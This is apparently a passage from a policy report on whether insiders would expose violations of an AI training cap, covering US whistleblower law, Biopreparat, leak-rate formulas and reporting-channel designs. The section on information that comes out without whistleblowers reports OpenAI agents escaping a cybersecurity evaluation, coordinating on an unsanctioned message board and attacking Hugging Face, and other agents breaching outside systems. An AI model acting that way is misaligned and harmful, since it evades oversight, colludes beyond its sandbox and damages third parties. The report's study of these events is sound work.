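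Keeping the toxin clearly breached Nixon's order, but accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Colby, a retired branch chief said he had decided on his own to keep it, because it was so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, and his deputy for plans both recalled clear instructions to destroy the stock. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that the order should apparently have reached the chemist in charge, Nathan Gordon, through the head of the agency's technical services. Gordon denied receiving it.

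It is less clear whether the United States had broken an international promise. Church said in his opening statement, printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the country made a solemn international commitment not to stockpile them. But Nixon's decisions of 1969 and 1970 were national policy. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect only in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. The CIA found the toxin less than two months into that period.

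Here a president made a promise and part of his government broke it, and in that situation a leadership that is complying benefits from exposure. The case is also poor evidence that American secrets leak easily. The information went up the chain of command and then to Congress, at a time when the CIA was under unusual political pressure and had a director who kept asking. Two or three cleared officers at a time had kept the Fort Detrick arrangement secret for 23 years, longer than Biopreparat operated before its first known defector.

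A Soviet analyst reading Colby's testimony would also have had reason to distrust its reassuring parts, because the FBI's double agent had already told Moscow that the American programme was secretly continuing.

### Biodefence projects near the treaty's limits

The biological weapons treaty also produced an accusation that nobody could settle. On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. Both tests used harmless substitutes for germs. The Pentagon had also drawn up plans to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

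The reporters relied on interviews with government officials, many of them unnamed. The bomb project had begun about four years earlier, while the anthrax work was still being planned.

The article did not show a violation. The convention permits work on germs for protective purposes but bans weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use, and a model bomb built to study a threat does not fit clearly into either category. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether it was legal. The Bush administration said that all three projects complied. The convention had no inspectorate to decide who was right, so a foreign government that wanted to accuse the United States of cheating could now cite American officials who had feared a violation.

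The projects were also legitimate secrets, at least according to the government, because an attacker could learn from publicity about a defensive test which weaknesses worry the defender. The *Times* reported that officials said the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason President Bush had rejected a draft agreement to strengthen the convention that summer. But the secrecy made the suspicion worse, because members of the convention exchange annual declarations about their biodefence work, and Washington had left these projects out of its own.

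The same problem could easily arise under a cap on training. An American agency might hide a small cluster of chips to test whether inspectors could detect it. This would be a sensible defensive experiment, but it would look exactly like cheating. The obvious remedy would be to declare the test confidentially in advance, but the agency would then have to trust the recipients with the test's design.

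### What American law lets AI employees report

The pressures on American AI insiders became widely known in May 2024. OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or lose their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, although many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

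California responded with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties had introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Two older laws also matter, one for employees in California and one for federal workers.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
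| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any federal, state or local law | Government agencies, or people with authority inside the employer |
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate |
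| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, Congress, or people with authority inside the employer |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Anyone, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it |

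SB 53 would do little for someone reporting a run above the cap. Its threshold for a catastrophic danger is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and exceeding the cap does not by itself create a danger on that scale. The older California statute would be more useful if Congress wrote the cap into federal law when it approved the agreement, because an employee could then report a breach as an ordinary violation of the law. That would also address the main complaint in the 2024 letter, at least for training runs.

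The federal bill covers more people and more dangers. Its best chance in 2026 was the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections in June. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). If this Congress does not finish the whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January 2027 and supporters would have to introduce it again. Democrats take over the majority that month (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

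Neither AI-specific measure protects an employee who goes to the press. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the federal bill leaves out the media and watchdog groups, and calls this a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. Whistleblower advocates have not settled whether to ask for more. In July 2026, the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recommended protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published the same month by two members of the same team, advised against this as unprecedented in the United States. That is an overstatement, because federal employees already have such protection for information that is not secret. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had talked to a reporter.

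Even a protected employee has a lot to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic. Roughly half of that is equity, which whistleblower statutes do not explicitly cover. Many AI workers are not US citizens and could lose their visas along with their jobs. Gitau and colleagues add that the federal bill may not protect researchers at outside organisations that test a company's models, though these researchers are among the people most likely to notice a false declaration.

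### Reporting to a treaty body

None of these laws names a foreign government or an international inspectorate as a protected recipient. The federal bill mentions "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without defining it. A lawyer might argue that a treaty body qualifies, but few employees would want to be the first to test that argument.

Other laws make such a report dangerous. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to report a suspected violation of the law, but only if they reveal it in confidence to an American official or a lawyer. Someone who takes a trade secret intending to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. The Espionage Act, which has no exception for people who expose wrongdoing, makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with the heaviest penalties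 for giving it to a foreign government.

A message saying that a company broke the cap contains no technology subject to export controls, but the chip designs or technical files that would prove it might. The regulations also count the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Showing the evidence to a foreign inspector from an international body could therefore require a licence.

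American law thus sends an insider's report to American authorities. If a company has cheated, Washington can investigate, correct the breach and decide what to tell Beijing. If Washington itself has cheated, the lawful channels lead back to the government that broke the agreement, and Beijing will hear nothing unless Congress or a newspaper publicizes the breach. The press can do so because the Constitution strongly protects publishers, even when their source goes to prison. The openness that the asymmetry argument relies on therefore comes more from journalists and politicians than from whistleblower law. Congress could exempt reports to a treaty body when it put the agreement into effect, but this would allow some disclosures to foreigners that existing laws were written to prevent.

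### How whistleblowers have behaved

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to learn what makes people come forward. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields, including motives, retaliation and the order in which the person approached recipients.

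Half of the whistleblowers reported internally first, and the other half went straight to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. Reporting internally first helps a government that wants to comply, because employers often hear about a problem before outsiders do and have a chance to fix it. If the employer ignores the report, though, the whistleblower tends to go to someone more independent.

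At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of about 3 years and an average of about 7. A reporting channel might shorten that, but the figures suggest that even successful whistleblowing in open societies often takes longer than a training run. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 43 per cent damaged their careers.

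These figures describe people who reported and became well known for it. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who stayed silent and those whose reports had no effect, and that famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous sources. The study therefore cannot show what share of witnesses to a violation report it, which is the most important number for estimating the reporting asymmetry. The sample is also small, with 30 cases, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points. And since at least 73 per cent of the cases happened in the United States, the study cannot compare open states with closed ones.

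### What comes out without a whistleblower

Much information about American AI becomes public without whistleblowers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents.

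Other AI developers also reported incidents in which agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 makes some disclosure compulsory. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists duties to publish a safety framework, to post a report before releasing a new frontier model, and to send risk assessments and critical incident reports to a state office. Companies that sell securities to the public must also disclose major risks and commitments, and large computing contracts give a rival some idea of how much training a company could do.

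Beijing could learn all of this by reading the news. Chinese companies and courts would be unlikely to produce a comparable account of a Chinese incident against the government's wishes. The OpenAI incidents are, however, imperfect evidence of whether a breach of a training cap would be exposed. The break-in had a victim outside the company, which gave other people a reason to investigate. A training run that is 30 per cent too large has no specific victim, and an outside evaluator would find it only if the evaluator had been checking how much computing was used.

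Insiders can still attract attention quickly. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned with a warning about existential risk. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by the 10th, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill largely motivated by the resignation. The researcher had not alleged that anyone had broken a rule, but an engineer with evidence of a broken treaty would probably find at least as large an audience. If an American company carried out an illegal training run with several hundred ordinary employees, disclosure within a year seems likely.

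### Classified AI projects

Washington could instead run a forbidden project in a classified facility, where the Espionage Act would help keep the staff quiet. This raises the question of whether such a project would leak any faster than a Chinese one.

American classified work leaks, but it can take years. A fifth of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample came from intelligence, and the National Security Agency (NSA) appears in it three times. One of the whistleblowers was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who told *The New York Times* about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. The wiretapping began in October 2001, but the newspaper didn't publish its account until December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The CIA toxin stayed hidden for five years and the model germ bomb for about four.

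If secrets like these last four to five years on average, each has roughly a one in five chance of coming out in any given year. That is probably too high for a hidden AI project, because the average includes only secrets that somebody eventually revealed. It is still well above what the record suggests for a protected Chinese project, where no known case has come out in time to matter, and far below what one would expect at an American company. A cleared project therefore greatly reduces the asymmetry but does not remove it.

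Cleared employees can also report to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, which may stop a violation without publicising it. Congress has been extending protection to the contractors who do much of this work. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would protect defence contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal official (congress.wiki, 2026), and the bill was on the House's list for 30 November (Newsroom America, 2026). Such protections make it more likely that Washington would discover its own breach, but they do little to reassure Beijing, which would not see the reports.

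The hardest part of hiding an American project might be recruiting for it. The leading researchers work for a few companies, and Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit. If several hundred of its members took government jobs and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would notice. Rotblat wanted scientists to watch for this sign. A government could avoid it by leaving the researchers where they are and classifying part of a company's work, but then the people who know about the project would spend every day around colleagues who don't.

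## Calculating the gap in detection

The evidence so far supports only rough judgements of how likely insiders are to report in each state. A short formula turns these judgements into numbers. The results are no more accurate than the inputs, but they show which inputs matter most.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose that n people know about a violation, and that each has the same probability q of reporting it to the Verifier within a year. One particular person stays silent with probability 1 − q. If the insiders decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one report is the remainder:

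P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The miss rate is 1 − P. The values of n and q in this table are illustrative.

| People who know | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Let q be 1 per cent in the open state and 0.01 per cent in the closed one. With 300 insiders on each side, the chance of a report is 95 per cent in the open state and 3 per cent in the closed one, a reporting asymmetry of 92 percentage points. With 30 insiders on each side, the chances fall to 26 per cent and 0.3 per cent. A 30-person project in the open state would therefore go unreported about three times in four.

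The same percentages recur in the table because, when q is small, P depends almost entirely on n times q, the expected number of reports. A closed state with 3,000 people who know the secret runs the same risk of a report as an open state with 30. The chance of a report reaches 50% with 69 insiders at the open state's rate and about 6,900 at the closed state's.

The length of a run matters in the same way. If a run takes three months, 300 insiders have only 75 person-years to report it. Even on the generous assumption, the chance that someone in the open state reports the run before it finishes drops from 95 to 53 per cent.

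### How many people would know

The contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted give a starting point for n. At the open rate, GPT-4's 287 contributors imply a 94 per cent chance of a report within a year, and the chances for Llama 3 (529 contributors) and Gemini (1,254) are above 99 per cent. At the closed rate, the chances are about 3, 5 and 12 per cent respectively. The lists also identify smaller groups of "core contributors": 85 for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. If only GPT-4's 85 core contributors knew enough to report, the chance in the open state would fall to 57 per cent.

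These counts come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, and the companies defined "contributor" differently, so the counts are historical examples, not forecasts. Scher's more recent estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers describes the pool from which a project could recruit, not the size of a team.

The type of violation also affects n. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would know about a false declaration are researchers, the officials who ordered it and any engineers who deceive the monitoring equipment. A hidden run in a declared data centre adds the staff who manage the chips, and a secret data centre adds many more people. But n should include only people who can recognise a violation. An electrician may wire a secret data centre without knowing that it is secret, and an engineer may know the exact size of a run without seeing what the government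 declared.

### A rate from Biopreparat

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a version of this formula to estimate how often insiders leak. We can make a similar estimate for the Soviet biological weapons programme. About 14.5 years passed between the convention taking effect and Pasechnik's defection, so the annual rate per insider is one report divided by the product of 14.5 and the number of insiders. The difficulty is deciding who was an insider.

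*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the whole programme at about 70,000 people and Biopreparat's scientists and engineers at 9,000. Alibek put Biopreparat's total staff at 32,000, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had at least 1,000 pathogen experts. The number cleared to know that the work was offensive may have been much smaller. According to a book presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute, had that clearance. If the same share applied across Biopreparat's 32,000 employees, about 230 people were cleared to know.

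| Who counts as an insider | People | Reports per million person-years | Chance of a report in a year from 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 70,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
| All Biopreparat staff | 32,000 | 2 | 0.06% |
| Biopreparat scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Pathogen experts, low estimate | 1,000 | 69 | 2% |
| Staff cleared to know the purpose | About 230 | 300 | 9% |

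The estimated rate varies 300-fold depending on who is counted as having known. Clearance records probably understate that number. CISSM also quotes Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, as saying that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. If he was right, the rate is closer to 8 in a million than to 300 in a million. The illustrative closed rate of 0.01 per cent, or 100 in a million, lies between the bottom two rows, so it is reasonable only if no more than about a thousand people knew.

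When using these rates, insiders need to be counted the same way on both sides of the calculation. The bottom row applies to a project in which 300 people all know they are breaking the agreement. If a cover story means that only 30 of them know, the same rate gives a chance of a report of about 1 per cent a year instead of 9 per cent.

A single defection is also very weak evidence. Even if every other assumption held, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about a fortieth of each rate to nearly four times it. The calculation treats the number of staff as constant, although Biopreparat was new in 1975. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the risk over time for a changing workforce. With that method, every rate in the table would double if the staff grew steadily from almost nothing. CISSM lists two more defectors in 1992, and counting them would multiply the rates by about 2.5,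 but they left after the Soviet state had collapsed.

Grimes's own cases provide a comparison with an open state. He estimated annual leak rates of about 4 in a million for the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme and for the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He estimated a rate of 245 in a million for flawed forensic work at the FBI. He meant these as lower limits. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees as insiders, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and he assumed only an even chance of exposure by the date the secret came out.

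Applying the same method to Biopreparat's 32,000 employees gives about 1.5 in a million. On this measure, a Soviet weapons worker was roughly a third as likely to reveal the secret as an NSA employee, rather than a hundredth as likely. The comparison rests on one leak from each side, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it fits the earlier finding that the asymmetry is much smaller when both governments use secret projects.

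The open rate of 1 per cent has weaker support than the closed rate. Even the FBI figure would give only a 7 per cent chance that any of 300 insiders would report in a year. Employees of an AI company are freer to talk than FBI staff and have a more attentive press, so a higher rate is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, a company with 300 insiders would have a 26 per cent chance of exposure, and the asymmetry would be about 23 percentage points instead of 92.

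### What silence and accusations tell a Verifier

The earlier calculation of what a rival can infer from silence applies to both states. Suppose again that each government puts the chance that the other is cheating at 20 per cent, but that the cheating would now involve 300 insiders. After a year without a report, Beijing's estimate falls to about 1 per cent. For the closed state, the chance of unreported cheating is 0.2 × 0.97, or 0.194, so Washington's estimate falls only to 19.5 per cent.

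Waiting does not help Washington much. At the closed rate, its estimate would reach 1 per cent only after more than a century without an insider report. At the highest of the Biopreparat rates, this would take about 35 years.

An accusation is also less informative when it comes from the closed state. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone makes a false accusation, whether or not the state is cheating. An accusation would raise the Verifier's estimate of the probability of cheating from 20 to 71 per cent for the open state, but only to 24 per cent for the closed one. True accusations from the closed state are so rare that a mistake or a lie is usually the better explanation, as it was with Curveball. If the chance of a false accusation were 1 per cent, the estimates would rise to 96 and 50 per cent.

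These figures give all accusations equal weight. A report that gives the address of a hidden data centre deserves more weight than a rumour, because the Verifier can check it. Rewards could encourage more invented claims, although Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations.

Protecting the insider may also reduce what a report proves. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) seeks a mechanism that protects any single report while still allowing useful decisions about whom to audit. It aims to let an accused employee credibly point to other explanations for an audit, which is easier when several people are likely to report. In the closed state, the Verifier might receive one report in decades, and it cannot give that report much weight if its response must look as though it could have happened anyway.

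### Insiders who stay silent together

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but the KGB's briefings gave every Soviet weapons scientist who believed them the same reason to keep quiet.

Suppose instead that in the open-state example there is a 50 per cent chance that all 300 insiders think the violation is justified, perhaps because they believe China is cheating, and that nobody reports if so. Otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^300), or 50 per cent instead of 95. Adding another 3,000 people would hardly raise it, because half the time none of them would report either. A year without reports would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of cheating only to 11 per cent, instead of 1.

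Shared fear has the same effect in a closed state, where one well-publicised arrest can silence a whole institute. Shared alarm about the project itself could instead increase reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that people in a secret project may report it because they fear what it could create. Few Soviet biologists expected their own programme to kill them, which is a reason to think AI insiders might report more often than the Biopreparat rates imply. This applies only to researchers who have that fear, and a government choosing staff for a forbidden project can avoid them.

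Insiders may also respond to how many other people know. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) models a person who is deciding whether to intervene in front of N witnesses and worries that at least one will disapprove. The perceived risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the perceived chance that any one witness disapproves. This has the same form as the detection formula, but here a larger N discourages action. With the paper's example of r = 12 per cent, ten witnesses make the perceived risk 72 per cent. In a closed state, a colleague who disapproves might report the insider to the security service.

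People also leave reporting to each other. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if one person makes a sacrifice, but each would prefer that someone else make it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises the research on how group size affects this. In theory, each member of a larger group is less likely to act, and the group is also less likely to produce a volunteer. Experiments support the prediction about individuals but usually not the one about groups.

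Campos-Mercade offers an explanation in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020). In his experiment, one, two or three people with €10 each could pay €3 to give €5 to someone who had nothing, and only one of them needed to pay. When most participants would pay if alone, a lone person was more likely to help than a group. When few would, a group was more likely to help. In data from 80 earlier studies of bystanders, a lone person was more likely to help than a group only when lone people helped more than about 80 per cent of the time.

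Every reporting rate considered here is far below 80 per cent, so additional witnesses should still raise the chance of a report, though by less than the formula predicts. However, the evidence comes from small groups of people who had little to lose, so we can infer little from it about how the chance of a report would differ between groups of 30 and 300 people who could go to prison.

An insider's motive also affects whether they report. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, ran a bargaining game in which some players knew how much money was available and could tell the others. An earlier version of the paper reports that these players did not leave disclosure to others when they stood to gain from it themselves, but often did when it would help only other people. Beri and Baker found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers they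 studied had apparently moral reasons for reporting. People with those reasons are the most likely to assume that a colleague will report.

### When AI does the research

Automation reduces n. If AI systems take over nine tenths of the work that 300 people did, 30 insiders remain. The open state's chance of exposure falls from 95 to 26 per cent, and the closed state's from 3 to 0.3 per cent. With five insiders, the chances are 5 and 0.05 per cent.

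The reporting asymmetry therefore shrinks from 92 points to 26 and then to 5, but only because American cheating becomes almost as hard to detect as Chinese cheating. Chinese cheating becomes no easier to detect, and Beijing loses most of the reassurance that American openness gives it.

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. He notes that they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. He also cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A few people with AI assistants could therefore do forbidden research on very few chips, but a large training run still needs a data centre and the people who build, supply and maintain it.

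### AI systems as reporters

If AI systems replace the human insiders, they might also replace them as witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. Much of what keeps human insiders quiet would not affect an AI system, which has no family to threaten or pension to lose.

A developer can retrain an AI whistleblower, however. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) support AI whistleblowing in principle but point out that a system's producer can monitor and modify its behaviour and internal workings. They propose authorised channels from a company's compliance office to an independent auditor and then a regulator, with screening for false reports and attempts to game the system. That could work when the producer is a company and the regulator wants to know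 about violations. In a closed state that is itself breaking the agreement, the same government would control the producer and every channel.

The best available experiment also suggests that AI reporting depends heavily on instructions. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave four AI models simulated office tasks in which a document contained a message for another AI system. Some messages asked for something harmful, such as cancelling a reservation and concealing the change. The models told their user about a harmful message in 16 of 128 sessions when they had no instructions to report such messages, and in 127 of 128 when one added sentence asked them to. When a simple cipher disguised the harmful messages, the models reported them in 0 sessions without the added sentence and 70 with it.

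The experiment measured whether an assistant informs its user, which is much easier than informing foreign inspectors about its developer. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that whoever writes the instructions largely decides whether the system reports, and a government running a forbidden project would write them itself.

Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. With the disguised harmful messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol notified its user in none of 32 sessions without the added sentence and in all 32 with it. A thousand copies of such a model are therefore closer to one insider than to a thousand independent ones. If the model is wrong about what counts as a violation, the Verifier could receive the same false alarm from all thousand copies.

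A reporting requirement could still help a government that wants to comply, since it might catch a company or agency that broke the cap without permission. To rely on it against a rival state, the Verifier would have to confirm that the approved models were doing the work, which it cannot do inside a project it does not know about. Baker and colleagues reply that someone would have to remove the reporting behaviour or decline to install it, and could become a whistleblower. If this took five engineers who would not otherwise have known about the project, it would raise the chance of a report by at most 5 percentage points at the open rate and about 0.05 percentage points at the closed rate.

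## Designing a reporting channel that works in a closed state

At the illustrative reporting rate for a closed state, 300 insiders have a 3 per cent chance of producing at least one report in a year. To raise that chance to 50 per cent, a reporting channel would have to make each insider about 23 times as likely to report, or about 230 times as likely if there were only 30 insiders. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed design for such a channel, and most of its steps address a specific way a government could silence its staff.

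### Scheduled visits to a secured building

Baker and colleagues point out that the usual encrypted messaging tools don't protect an insider who is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. They propose that insiders report in person instead, in a building that the Verifier secures, perhaps near the company's offices.

If visits were voluntary, anyone who entered that building would give themselves away. The agreement would therefore require the Prover to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that an outside observer could learn nothing from their length. Pasechnik had to wait for a trip to Paris before he could speak safely to a foreign official, whereas a Chinese engineer under this scheme would have an appointment every few months.

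One full-time interviewer could handle visits from about 1,000 employees if each came for half an hour every three months, which adds up to 2,000 hours a year. Covering the whole supply chain would be much harder, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would invite mainly the most relevant staff, and leave people who are not closely watched to use anonymous internet tools. The visits need to be frequent. If an employee went only every six months, a three-month training run would have an even chance of starting and finishing between two visits.

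The Prover would know best who the relevant employees are, but might leave out those who had seen a violation. The Verifier could compare the list with publications and social media. Some of the names at Chinese companies are already public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 177 contributors for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 authors for Kimi K2. The Verifier could also check that the number of people in each role is plausible and test whether visitors know what their jobs require. If the Prover sent impostors, any of them could reveal the deception.

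Some witnesses would not know what their employer had declared, so the Verifier would ask visitors to check the declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who had used 20,000 chips for four months would notice a declaration of 5,000. In a low-tech version, the Prover loads the declarations onto a personal computer for the employee to read. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier takes only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, to confirm that the employer has shown its staff the same claims it made elsewhere.

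The design also has to protect the Prover's secrets, or the Prover would not agree to it. The two governments would agree beforehand that employees may describe a violation in general terms and give some information on where to look, but may not hand over copies of models, data or code. They would also agree on which questions the Verifier may ask, so that the Prover could learn from its employees if the Verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. But this check gives the Prover a legitimate reason to question everyone who comes back from a visit, and a frightened employee might not see much difference between that and an interrogation.

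Rewards and asylum are meant to offset what the insider stands to lose. Scher suggests modelling the rewards on the American SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a state that breaks a treaty may not pay a fine, so the reward would probably have to be a fixed sum. Baker and colleagues would hold back the reward until the Verifier had confirmed the allegation. Asylum has to be granted sooner, because the insider is in danger as soon as the government suspects them. An informant who lies, as Curveball did, could therefore still obtain asylum.

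### Pooled answers and sanctuary in a third state

The Verifier's response may give the whistleblower away even if nobody can tell who spoke during the visits. If inspectors go straight to a hidden data centre that ten people knew about, the security service has only ten suspects, although a thousand employees may have attended.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to reveal much less. Each employee would travel to a secure neutral facility and answer one yes-or-no question about whether they know of a violation. The facility would combine many answers and report the result to both governments. In a related version, a large group would use a digital system over many days, and the system would release anonymised results only at the end.

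However, the Verifier can't easily tell mistakes from real warnings. Suppose 100 employees answer and each has a 1 per cent chance of saying yes by mistake. The chance of at least one yes when nothing is wrong is then 63 per cent. If the Verifier ignored any total below five, false alarms would fall to about 1 in 300, but a lone honest witness would almost never trigger an alarm. That is a serious problem in a closed state, where even one willing witness is rare. Inspectors also can't tell from a total where to look.

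Harack and colleagues also suggest giving the whistleblower and their family permanent sanctuary in a third state aligned with neither side. The whistleblower could then give a full account and answer follow-up questions for months, as Pasechnik did in Britain. Going to a neutral country might also feel less like joining the enemy. However, Harack and colleagues warn that someone who defects to the Verifier could reveal every important secret they know. A third state would reduce that risk only if it kept the whistleblower away from the Verifier's intelligence officers.

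### What survives the objections

Harack and colleagues doubt that insiders can be relied on when the stakes are high, because a determined government could still keep witnesses out of the programme or choose loyal staff. They add that the government could privately threaten employees or their relatives, and let employees believe that it would identify whoever spoke or punish the whole group. The Verifier has no practical way to rule this out. Harack and colleagues therefore see a use for whistleblower programmes in areas such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

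The threat to punish everyone is particularly hard to counter. Because pooling hides individual answers, loyal employees can't prove that they said no. If the total is three, the government knows that at least three people in the group either made a mistake or informed on it, and it may not care which.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of hidden work. Extensive checks on the Prover's digital systems might prove that particular employees had seen particular information, so the Verifier would know that the people visiting the facility included potential witnesses. This would work for systems the Prover had declared, but not for a data centre the Verifier didn't know about.

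The design should still work reasonably well against a company that cheats without its government's approval. A Chinese company can fire or sue an engineer, but it cannot impose an exit ban or arrest a relative on its own. If Beijing wanted to comply, it would have reason to let the company's staff speak. The anonymous Huawei employee would probably have used such a channel, or at least had less need to post on GitHub.

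The visits would also let the Verifier check that known researchers still attend. A government that moved 200 of them into a secret project would have to keep sending them to the building to lie, or explain why they had stopped coming. The draft agreement includes a related measure, monitoring the employment of researchers who used to do work that is now restricted. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Checking attendance works even if nobody confesses, but it misses recent graduates and anyone else the Verifier did not know about.

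Small groups of specialists are easier to cover. To defeat the security features of AI chips, a state would probably need hardware security researchers. One researcher in the field told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. A Verifier could plausibly invite nearly all the leading people in a field of that size, though it would first have to identify the Chinese ones.

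These remaining benefits make a secret project harder to recruit for but do little to make its staff report it, so it would be too optimistic to assume that the channel multiplies the reporting rate by 23 inside a protected state project.

### Whistleblower clauses in draft agreements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral settings. It rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. A reporting office could open that soon, but persuading Chinese engineers to speak freely there would be much harder.

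The draft agreement from November 2025, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts similar ideas into treaty language. It protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families and close associates. It cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent such reports. It prohibits retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and treats it as a violation of the agreement. Each state must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection, provide travel documents that guarantee safe passage, and help them leave securely.

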